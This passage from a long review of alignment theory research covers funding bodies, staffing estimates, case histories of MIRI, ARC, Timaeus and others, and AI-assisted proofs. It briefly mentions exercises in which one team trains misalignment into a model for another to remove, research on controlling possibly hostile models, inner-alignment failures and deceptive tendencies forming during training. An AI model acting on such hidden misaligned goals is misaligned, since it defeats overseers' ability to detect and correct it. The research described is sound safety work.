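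The third way is to have one team train misalignment into a model and another try to remove it without knowing how the first team did it. This gives theorists a definite answer about a failure that would otherwise remain hypothetical. It could also make an obscure problem visible to the leaders Dai has in mind. But the first team can only build the kinds of misalignment it has thought of, so a remedy that works in this exercise may still fail against misalignment that arises unintentionally in training.

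## Money, staff and computing: what a small group can afford

A subproblem takes months of funded work, and funders decide who may apply, what applicants must promise and when the money arrives. Until recently, most alignment theorists worked alone or in groups of a few people. In 2026 a new organisation, Resolution, raised up to $160 million for theory and related experiments, while two of the programmes that small groups had relied on closed to applications.

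### How many people work on each problem

Arb Research's 2025 review estimates the staff on most lines of work in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is the work of one person employed full time.

| Line of work | Estimated FTE |
| --- | --- |
| Learning-theoretic agenda, including infra-Bayesianism | 3 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations, including ARC's mechanistic estimates | 1–10 |
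| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| Tiling | 1–10 |
| Corrigibility (two entries) | 1–10 each |
| Learning dynamics, including singular learning theory | 10–50 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 |

A reader can learn little from an estimate of 1 to 10 except that the group is small. The eight entries under "Theory" that have an estimate add up to between 14 and 73 FTE. That total counts some people more than once, since John Wentworth and David Lorell appear under both natural abstractions and corrigibility. It also omits everyone in agent foundations, the broadest entry, which has no estimate. The reviewers, who are not specialists in most of these subjects, warn that relying on public information makes their estimates wrong by a further unknown factor.

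The figures also predate Resolution, which has since merged with Timaeus and recruited several of the people Arb Research listed under asymptotic guarantees. A few job changes can transform a line of work as small as the learning-theoretic agenda, which has three people.

### What a grant buys

The Long-Term Future Fund supported many individual researchers. The grant report *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists $982,469 in grants to 18 recipients, an average of about $54,600. In 2024 the fund published a fictionalised list of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, which included a six-month stipend for independent safety research. If the average grant in 2021 paid for six months, a year of one researcher's work cost about $109,000. This estimate is rough because the six-month figure comes from a different year and some of the 18 recipients may have spent the money on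 other things.

An employee costs more than an independent researcher because the employer also pays for taxes, an office and administration. The table uses assumed annual costs of $110,000 for an independent researcher and $250,000 for an employee of a small organisation. The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's grant programme, makes its awards in pounds. They are converted here to dollars at the rate implied by OpenAI's contribution to the programme, which was £5.6 million or $7.5 million.

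| Grant | Amount | Months of one independent researcher | Months of one employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LTFF average, July 2021 | $54,600 | 6 | 3 |
| Alignment Project, smallest | £50,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Alignment Project, average | £450,000 | 66 | 29 |
| Alignment Project, largest | £1 million | 146 | 64 |

A group with three employees would spend the average Alignment Project award in under ten months. None of these figures includes computing, which costs almost nothing when proving theorems about natural latents but a lot when testing them on large models. Empirical safety groups can be far more expensive. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work from models that may be hostile, runs on a $36 million grant.

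### The main funders and their terms

That grant came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also paid for Arb Research's review. Coefficient can move quickly, as when it confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation. By September 2026 it was also advertising *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives on problems that nobody currently takes responsibility for. The call suits someone with a plan for an organisation better than a theorist who wants two more years to finish a proof.

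The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It gave away $34 million in 2025, 86 per cent of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). For 2026, it planned to distribute $10–20 million in its main track, with six recommenders judging applications. The grants directory Granted AI describes eligible applicants as incorporated organisations, which would exclude a theorist working alone.

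Each SFF recommender draws a curve for every applicant, estimating how much good another dollar would do given how much the applicant has already received. The recommenders then take turns giving money to the applicant whose next dollar they value most. Suppose a recommender values a two-person theory group's first $200,000 at 10 units of good per dollar and anything beyond that at 3, and values a large organisation's first $2 million at 5 per dollar. The recommender would give the theory group $200,000 first, then fund the large organisation. This suits small groups well if the recommender has had time to understand their work.

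Recommenders have little time to assess each application. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes his fourth round as a recommender, in 2026. More than 200 applications remained after a first filter, and recommenders were supposed to spend about 30 hours in total, or nine minutes per application. He spent longer and still thought the process was breaking down. Good applicants were no longer scarce by then. He had struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but by 2025, according to his *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, many of the good ones were outgrowing what the fund could support.

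The LTFF is closing. Its managers have moved almost all its applications to Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which donors choose whose evaluations to follow and split the cost of grants they agree on. *Closing the LTFF* estimates the first round at $15–25 million, with further rounds about every three months. Individuals can apply, and the form has four required questions, on the work, the use of the money, the people and the logistics. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and the organisers expect to make recommendations by about 23 October. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, is also starting a Transformative AI Fund that accepts applications from individuals and new organisations at any time. Its seed grant of about $1 million would pay for roughly 18 grants of the LTFF's average size in 2021.

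The Alignment Project is the most demanding of these programmes and the most open about its terms. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required first-round applicants to belong to a university, a registered non-profit or a company. They submitted up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor". The assessors looked at relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and whether the team could deliver.

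UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute's fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and announced awards to 60 in February 2026, so at most 7.5 per cent of applications succeeded. By then the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, partly because of OpenAI's contribution. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said its money would not influence the choice of projects.

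UK AISI planned to open a second round of *The Alignment Project* in summer 2026 but did not. By August it had posted a notice on the project's website that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It did not explain why in the notice. Several people from the team that ran the first round had joined Resolution by then, which may or may not be connected.

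### Which problems the terms favour

Short grants favour problems that produce something quickly. Suppose each attempt at a proof takes six months and has an independent 30 per cent chance of success. A theorist with a six-month grant has a 70 per cent chance of having no proof to show when applying for the next one. With three years of funding, the same theorist could make six attempts and would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, so the problem is a sensible choice only with the longer funding.

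Milestone reports have a similar effect. Someone training models can promise a dataset in March and an experiment in June, but a theorist can't promise to prove a theorem by June and may not yet know which definition it needs. A theorist can promise to work out small cases or look for counterexamples, and UK AISI's research sponsors could help by recognising a useful counterexample as a result. The programme also paid monthly in arrears, except in special cases. A group with three employees costing $250,000 a year each would need about $62,500 in reserve just to cover the first month, which a university can manage more easily than a new independent group.

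An evaluator with nine minutes can recognise a familiar problem but can rarely follow an unfamiliar argument. That favours what Wei Dai calls legible problems, regardless of their importance. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip subjects that don't interest them. This should give them more time for the applications they read, but an unusual theory proposal will then need at least one evaluator who cares about it.

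Access to models also limits which problems a small group can study. Resolution expects that some of the most capable models will not be widely available for significant periods after their development, and that developers may refuse to share them with outsiders who lack strong security. A small group can still work on decision theory, study open models, or run experiments through a commercial service, but it will find it much harder to study how the newest models generalise or to use them in its research. The Alignment Project offered computing credits, which help with cost but don't give access to unreleased models.

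Money probably relieves the shortage of mentors more slowly than any other constraint. A complexity theorist who takes up a question about debate already knows most of the necessary mathematics and can ask colleagues to check a proof. A newcomer to infra-Bayesianism has perhaps three people to learn from. If each of them can supervise two newcomers properly, the agenda can take on only six at a time, however much a donor offers. Funding therefore tends to go to problems that connect to an established discipline, and theories that need their own vocabulary are at a disadvantage even when funders like them.

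### From Sequent to Resolution

Resolution's founders want to remove several of these limits at once by building a large organisation. They launched it in June 2026 as Sequent and renamed it two weeks later because, according to Resolution, a former colleague had started a formal verification company with the same name about a month before them.

The founding team came from UK AISI and Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist and one of the inventors of debate, left with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of its alignment team. Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, joined with his colleagues Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. The main office is in Berkeley, and other researchers work from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. The founders aim to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years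 of the launch. By early August they had merged with Timaeus and were approaching 30 staff, according to a recruitment notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

The two groups had already worked together, and each needed something the other studied. Singular learning theory might show when during training an intervention would most affect a model's behaviour, but it does not specify which behaviour to aim for. Debate and similar methods could provide that target, but only if training reaches the right equilibrium. The merger at least brings together people who study how to define the target and people who study how training works.

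At launch, Resolution's founders hoped to raise $100–150 million. Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far, granted a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on successful hiring and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups. The rest pays for staff, the use of language models, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not for training large models. Salaries are well above those at universities and most non-profits, although Resolution does not try to match the shares that AI companies offer.

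Resolution has not announced how long the grant should last, so its cost per person can only be estimated by assuming a duration. If the staff grew steadily from 30 to 60 over two years and spent the grant's whole base amount, the cost would be $1.2 million for each of 90 staff-years. If the same money also covered a third year with 60 staff, the cost would be $720,000 per staff-year. Both figures are many times the $109,000 estimated for an independent researcher, largely because the founders intend to spend heavily on computing for automated research, which they expect to account for most of their impact.

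Resolution describes its structure as federated. A handful of research directors control the direction, culture and hiring of their own divisions, and report to Irving. The possible divisions include scalable oversight, learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory and the study of models' "personas", but the final list depends on which directors join. The founders decided against moving to an AI company, even though it would have solved their problems with security and model access. They wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found only obstacles, and they thought company research had narrowed to too few approaches.

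### The argument over size

The founders argue for a large organisation partly because they believe superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years, while people in one building can do it every week. The founders also point out that no non-profit working on theory has yet changed how developers train the largest models, and they think this would take more engineering than a small group can provide.

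Fixed costs are another reason. If a group of n people has a fixed cost F and pays c for each person, the cost per person is

c + F/n

If a developer shared its best models only with groups that spent $1.5 million a year on security, that would add $300,000 per person to the costs of a five-person group but only $25,000 per person for a group of 60. A large organisation can also offer donors one place to put a large sum, which matters if they have little time to compare applications.

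The drawbacks of size are harder to put in a budget. Resolution itself attributes the success of small alignment teams to research focus, leaders with strong opinions, distinct cultures and little need for coordination. A group of six has 15 possible pairs of people, and a group of 60 has 1,770. Splitting the 60 into five divisions of twelve, with only the directors talking across divisions, reduces that to 340 pairs. But only ten of those pairs would connect different areas, and the areas were combined mainly so that they would interact. Sharing an office should create more connections than this, but it would reduce some of the independence that the structure is meant to protect.

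Independence is valuable because nobody knows which approach is right. Separate groups can make different mistakes, and a bad decision by one leader or funder doesn't affect the others. Resolution's founders acknowledge that their own organisation could face the same pressure towards uniformity that they saw in AI companies. Its dependence on a single donor adds to that risk, and it has a financial reason to grow because part of the grant depends on hiring. A group of three has much less to lose if it abandons its agenda after a bad year.

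The founders also worry about their effect on the rest of the field. They say that a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new teams already limits how much money funders can spend, and that they may make it worse by recruiting the same people. They also don't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so the field could lose mentors without gaining places for beginners. They suggest sharing tools, making grants to other groups and encouraging donors to fund smaller organisations. These measures would help with money and software, but they would not replace a senior researcher who left a group of four.

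UK AISI's first round gives some idea of what the same money could do in smaller grants. It turned down 41 shortlisted projects. At the average award, funding all of them would have cost about £18.5 million ($25 million), less than a quarter of Resolution's base grant. Some of the 41 presumably deserved to be rejected, and a collection of university projects could not do what Resolution plans to do with frontier models. Even so, there were probably other projects worth funding.

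The case for a large organisation is therefore much stronger for some problems than for others. Work on whether training reaches a safe equilibrium needs theorists, engineers and current models, which a large organisation can bring together. Someone trying to improve the definition of a natural latent mostly needs several years of secure income and a few people who will notice mistakes. Moving that person to Berkeley might help, but it isn't obviously worth several times the cost. Resolution is only a few months old, so neither side can yet cite its results as evidence.

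### Money expected from OpenAI and Anthropic

The balance between large and small groups could change again if people who have become rich from AI companies give their money away. So far the confirmed sums are modest. OpenAI has committed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, which Anthropic also backs. Resolution hopes for much larger amounts from the OpenAI Foundation, and from Anthropic's shareholders once Anthropic goes public, but it has not announced a grant from either.

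The largest figure in circulation is a forecast by Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan notes that this comes from Coefficient's own modelling, which nobody outside has verified, and that it depends on both OpenAI and Anthropic going public as planned. The figure also covers giving to every cause, and Berger did not predict how much would go to AI safety. EA Funds is nevertheless designing its new fund around the expectation that a great deal of money is coming.

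Stan points out that if funding for independent research on AI companies depends on those companies' share prices, a fall in the prices will also reduce scrutiny of the companies. Donors who still hold shares would also have a financial interest in what the researchers find. OpenAI's promise not to influence the Alignment Project's choices addresses direct interference, but not the caution of applicants who hope to be funded again.

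More money might not reach small theory groups either. Mowshowitz expects that new donors will by default choose safe, easily understood projects or hand the decision to cautious intermediaries who all make the same mistakes, and that they will miss small and strange opportunities. Even one-thousandth of the forecast $40 billion would be hard to spend well. It comes to $40 million a year, enough to employ 160 people at $250,000 each. That is more than twice Arb Research's highest total for theory, and most of the new recruits would need teaching.

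## Case histories: how particular groups chose, changed course or stopped

Some of the biggest changes of direction in alignment theory happened at groups that had enough money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave up its main research project in 2020, a year when it received so much in donations that it held no formal winter fundraiser. Other groups changed direction because they found a better question, because they expected to run out of time, or for reasons they never published. The reasons given here are mostly the groups' own, and organisations tend to describe their decisions favourably.

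### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI had already reversed its aim once. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk, and in 2013 it took up agent foundations.

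*MIRI posts its technical research agenda* records that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote MIRI's first technical agenda in 2014. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) explained that its purpose was "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Solutions to its problems were never supposed to tell anyone how to build an aligned system. For example, a ten-year-old who wonders what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity" is confused in much the same way as the best mathematicians of 1700, but a twenty-year-old who has learnt some later mathematics is not. Soares thought that everyone's ideas about "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI system were still confused in this way.

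This is a reasonable aim, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a group is achieving it. Soares admitted that for now people would have to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments. MIRI did make yearly forecasts of its progress in each research area, a job Scott Garrabrant took over from Soares in *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). Such forecasts can show how well researchers predict their own progress, but not whether the research area matters.

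In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research, which soon became its main one. Soares described it as an attempt to find new foundations for optimisation that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. The researchers built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell. Soares gave two practical reasons for the choice. Recent progress in machine learning had alarmed many of the staff, so they wanted to move faster, and the older agenda could use only an unusual kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers could contribute to the new one. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". MIRI aimed to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, and had added two by its 2018 fundraiser. By default, it no longer published its results.

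Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He also thought the field was working to a deadline and the project was moving too slowly to meet it. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others looked for something new. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year and had received about $6.4 million, so lack of money doesn't explain the decision.

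MIRI announced the failure of its favourite project more plainly than most groups do, but nobody outside had seen the details, so outsiders could not tell which of the three explanations was right. The same policy had already made other claims hard to check. In 2018, for example, Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem (when an agent can trust its successor) and said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually".

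After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from other groups, and did not expect their own next directions to resemble anything popular elsewhere. That is consistent, since one method's failure is not evidence that another will work. It also means that the experiment never tested MIRI's core belief that people cannot safely align systems built by today's methods.

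MIRI's public work, which it called unrepresentative of its research as a whole, has probably been more useful to others. In 2018 MIRI listed a forthcoming paper on inner alignment, by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and others, as part of its agent foundations work. The paper appeared in 2019 and described the kind of failure that experiments in CoinRun later demonstrated. Researchers are still developing infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI counted among its most interesting public work of 2020.

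MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up its general views. It maintained its agent-foundations team but did not try to expand it. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turned out to be more impressive than some of the staff had expected, which reduced their hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. At a US Senate forum on AI, for example, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking those present for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

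By 2024, MIRI's first objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its strategy update, MIRI conceded that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but rated every other known plan lower. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies were scarcer than appeals to the public. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed that communication and policy were now the top priority.

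The agent-foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had grown more doubtful that this type of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funds.

In the discussion of the announcement, one reader asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would drop the research that people could do during it. Someone at MIRI replied that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought its existence did more good than harm. Another participant had drafted an open letter against the closure but, after talking to the team, concluded that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than staying in an organisation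 that expected them to fail.

If MIRI's campaign succeeded, the world would still need the kind of slow research that MIRI had stopped supporting. MIRI's decision to stop makes more sense as a judgement about where it could contribute most than as a judgement that the problems had become unimportant.

The change was hard on the researchers. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the discussions leading to the decision, and later grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. More than a month after losing his job, he had no funding and had set up a page where readers could pay him directly. He still published new results on tiling in 2025, and Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher, developed the theory of condensation. A member of MIRI's communications team said in late 2024 that some alignment research continued there,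 "though much less than before".

No theorem or experiment had refuted agent foundations. MIRI's leaders mainly changed their view of how long the work would take compared with how long remained. A simple model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that a line of research needs T more years, and that the waiting time until dangerous AI follows an exponential distribution with a median of m years. The chance that the research finishes first is

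2^(−T/m)

In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how long it would take for artificial general intelligence to arrive, and the median answer was nine years. The table also gives a median of 30 years for comparison.

| Research still needs | Chance of finishing first, median of 30 years | Chance of finishing first, median of 9 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 93% | 79% |
| 15 years | 71% | 31% |

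So the prospects of a slow project can fall by more than half even if nobody learns anything new about the project itself.

### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, and its first major problem was eliciting latent knowledge, the puzzle of the diamond in the vault. ARC chose the problem because so many of Christiano's proposals for safe training had failed at the same point. It was easy to state but hard to make measurable progress on. Researchers could refute a proposed solution by describing a case in which it failed, but they couldn't tell whether the next proposal was any closer. A physicist who visited ARC for two weeks in late 2025 recalls in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* that the problem made philosophical sense but didn't suggest any concrete experiments on existing models.

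In 2022 ARC turned to heuristic arguments, which give good reasons for a conclusion without proving it. A standard example estimates how many pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near n, about one number in ln n is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, there would be roughly 6,250 such pairs below a million, but there are 8,169. The estimate is too low mainly because it ignores that n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Correcting for this, and for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes, raises it to about 8,250. ARC wanted a general theory of such reasoning that would also apply to neural networks. At one stage it described its work as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

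This was more definite than the question about the vault, but ARC still had no agreed test of a good heuristic argument. The matching sampling principle provided one, because anyone can check whether an estimate based on a network's structure does as well as sampling. ARC's 2026 account describes a cycle in which the principle led to concrete problems, and progress on them clarified the philosophy, which led to further results. Another ARC researcher wrote that theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since he first interned there in 2022.

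A precise question is also easier to share. ARC can ask one academic to extend the method to transformers and another to work on Turing machines, and neither needs to master the whole agenda. The visiting physicist got small projects suited to his background in statistical physics, and his daily work was mostly arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. ARC has remained small, at one to ten full-time equivalents by Arb Research's estimate. It paused hiring in January 2024, and Christiano became head of AI safety at a US government institute that spring. By the end of 2025 it was hiring again, typically through ten-week visits that could lead to a permanent job.

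ARC benefited from replacing vague questions with ones that have definite answers, but each new question is further from the original. Estimating the average output of a random network does not show whether a trained network represents that the diamond has been stolen. ARC has made the least progress on detecting anomalies, the part of its plan closest to the vault problem. It could therefore keep passing its own tests without getting nearer to its first goal. ARC can best guard against this by trying small trained networks early, even though random ones are more likely to give a publishable result.

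### Timaeus

Timaeus started in October 2023 with a mathematical theory, singular learning theory, rather than a particular failure to prevent. In its founding statement, Timaeus said it would seek breakthroughs in alignment using "deep ideas from mathematics and the sciences" and expected to broaden its agenda later. Its researchers worked remotely and held their seminars online.

They reasoned that structures form in a network as it learns and may leave traces that researchers can measure. If removing deceptive tendencies from a finished system is hopeless, people need to notice them while they are forming. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) put the group at ten or more full-time equivalents, with a question mark, and its publicly announced funding for 2023–24 at $700,050. If both figures were right, that would be at most about $70,000 per person for one year, so either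 many people worked part-time or the total left out some of the money.

The method for measuring learning coefficients passed an early test on networks whose true coefficients were known. But nobody tested whether the theory could predict which goal a network would learn, which is the question that matters most for alignment.

In January 2026 Timaeus was still recruiting independently, offering contractors $50–100 an hour. By June its leaders were helping to found Resolution. The reasons Resolution gave, described in the previous section, were a gap in the theory, a shortage of time and the difficulty of affecting the largest models from a small non-profit. Timaeus's leaders did not say that singular learning theory had failed. The theory is now one part of a portfolio, so it will be easier to drop if another part does better.

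### Orthogonal

Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal in Europe in 2023. She wanted to write down a mathematical goal that would lead to good results even if a superintelligent system pursued it as hard as possible. Her main candidate was QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval".

Suppose a researcher receives a question as a computer file, thinks about it for a day and saves an answer. Someone who could locate both files in a mathematical description of the universe could define a function that takes any other question and returns the answer she would have saved had she received that one instead. Her answer could include a new question for another such day, so a long chain of days would give her time to reflect. At the end she would specify how to score the AI system's actions. Nobody could calculate the result directly, but a sufficiently capable system could reason about what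 it would probably be.

The proposal is a formal variant of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition that uses one person's reflection instead of humanity's. It needs a reliable way to pick out a file inside a model of the universe, a theory of what would have happened if the file had been different, and a way to build a system that adopts a formal goal. All three are open problems. Partial success on one would not have shown that the whole plan could work, and no experiment on current models would have ruled it out.

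Leake expected "significant progress on ambitious alignment" within "months to years". Several researchers intended to join her full-time, and she hoped to raise money for more staff and a fellowship. She largely shared MIRI's view of the danger, and wanted Orthogonal to do the alignment research while other people tried to slow AI down to allow time for it. MIRI was beginning to campaign for a slowdown, but it later decided not to host any agent foundations research because it had too little hope in it.

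Orthogonal does not seem to have published an account of how the plan turned out. The group may have run out of money, found a flaw in the proposal, or lost confidence that there was enough time. A short closing statement would have helped anyone considering a similar plan, because the lesson to draw depends on which explanation is right.

### People working alone or in pairs

John Wentworth has kept to roughly the same problem for longer than most organisations have. He was working independently when he published *The Plan* in December 2021, and David Lorell joined him later. The plan was to resolve basic confusions about agency and abstraction before trying to specify human values. In his update at the end of 2022, he wrote that he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, three for the core theory and five for putting it into practice.

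By that estimate, the theory should have been nearly finished by the end of 2024. Wentworth and Lorell proved their main theorem about natural latents in 2025, but the critics' complaint about the lack of experiments still largely holds, so the work appears to be behind schedule, though not hopelessly so. They publish proofs quickly, which has exposed errors. In 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that one of Wentworth and Lorell's recent results about approximate redundancy was wrong. Lorell then published a version that used a different measure of distance between probability distributions. Gillen and Harwood, who were outside the partnership, could find the mistake because the proof was public, whereas outsiders could not check MIRI's non-public work.

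Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, asks what would happen if developers built an AI system that learnt the way the human brain does. Most people develop some concern for others, and he wants to know which innate drives produce it and whether a reward function could do the same for a machine. At the end of most years he publishes a review of his work and plans, and these reviews show how his focus has changed. For several years his main project was to work out how human social instincts operate in the brain. In November 2024 he published a sketch of an answer, and he has since written more about reward functions for AI. The change followed progress on the earlier question, not the loss of a grant. Part of his sketch makes claims about the brain, which neuroscientists can test without waiting for advanced AI.

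Dovetail began on a smaller scale, when Alex Altair, an independent researcher in agent foundations, received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2024 to pay someone to work with him. It grew into a fellowship. One of its main questions is whether a system that performs well in many different environments must have something like an agent's structure inside it. Fellows, who have included Harwood, usually work on parts of this question that they can finish in a few months, such as explaining or strengthening older theorems about when a good controller must contain a model of what it controls. The fellowship also trains people in a subject with very few teachers. It has not existed long enough to show whether the fellows' results can be combined to answer the larger question.

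### Why they changed, and whether they progressed

Lakatos would call a programme progressive if its revisions led to new predictions and some of them came true. That standard is hard to meet for groups that mainly produce definitions and proofs. The last column below is a judgement on the published work so far.

| Case | Early test that could have failed | Main reason for its latest change | Progressive? |
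| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI, agent foundations | Forecasts of its own progress | Expected time | Partly, because of the work on inner alignment |
| MIRI, non-public project | None that outsiders could see | Slow progress, judged against expected time | No sign of it |
| ARC | Comparison with sampling | A question that was easier to check | Yes for random networks, unknown for trained ones |
| Timaeus | Measurements with known answers | Limits of one theory, time and scale | To some extent for stages of training, not yet for goals |
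| Orthogonal | None published | Unknown | No sign of it |
| Wentworth and Lorell | Public proofs and a rough timetable | No change in the main problem | In mathematics, but with few predictions tested |
| Byrnes | Evidence from neuroscience | Progress on the previous question | Too little testing to say |
| Dovetail | Short projects with definite results | No major change | Too early to say |

The tests in the second column vary widely in quality. ARC's comparison and Timaeus's measurements can show that the researchers are wrong, whatever they would like to believe. A group's forecast of its own progress is a weaker test because the group usually judges that progress itself. A published proof falls in between because a reader can show that it is wrong but not that it is irrelevant.

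None of these groups abandoned a core belief because an experiment refuted it. MIRI came closest in 2020, when several years of disappointing results were evidence against its project, although its leaders could not say what the evidence showed. Empirical teams find it easier to decide to change course. According to the title of a report in Arb Research's list of work from 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team got negative results for sparse autoencoders and decided to give them lower priority. The team had tried the method on practical tasks, so it had a specific reason for the decision.

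In these cases, money has had less effect on which problem people chose than on who could continue. Demski did not change his mind about tiling when MIRI stopped paying him, but he had less time to work on it. A lack of resources can also stop a much larger group. OpenAI started its Superalignment team in 2023 to solve alignment in four years, and disbanded it the next year after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

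Surviving groups are over-represented in this comparison. Researchers who are still working publish papers, answer critics and appear in surveys. Those who spent a year on a bad idea and then took another job usually leave a few old posts or nothing. Suppose 20 groups each persist with one idea for five years, two of the ideas work, and the other 18 groups close without an explanation. Someone who later studies the survivors will find that persistence succeeded in both cases, although it failed nine times out of ten overall.

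The same bias affects how valuable early tests appear. ARC and Timaeus had good tests and are both still active in some form, but other groups may have had equally good tests, failed them quickly and disappeared. Those tests would have worked as intended, by saving somebody several years, but they would not appear in the table.

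## Automated research: which problems it makes easier

Small groups can now hand parts of a problem to AI systems, so their choice of problem depends partly on what those systems do well. Most theoretical projects involve choosing definitions, stating conjectures, proving them, testing them on real networks and judging whether the results matter. By late 2026, AI systems could do a lot of the proving. They could also run experiments, especially when there was a score to improve, but there was much less evidence that they could do the other steps.

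### Proofs

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, announced 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from a model that the company had not released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model got a result worth publishing on about 9 per cent of the 4,000. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

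Nobody has independently verified the collection as a whole. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the cause was a sign error in one paper, which also affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, the proof-checking language, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.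 Without them, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem it is good at.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published failures as well as successes. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026, which Thomas Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, because most were at problems Astra never solved. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved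 by someone, many of them in OpenAI's October release.

A group planning its own work has to budget for failures too. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average. At $300 an attempt and two successes in 68, each success costs $10,200. The lemmas in a typical alignment paper are probably much easier than Bloom's problems. If one $300 attempt in five succeeded, a lemma would cost $1,500, or about a day and a half of work by an employee who costs $250,000 a year.

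Company figures can make automated research look cheaper than it is. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions for ten results it announced in August would cost about $2,000 in total. But OpenAI had selected those ten results, and people then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

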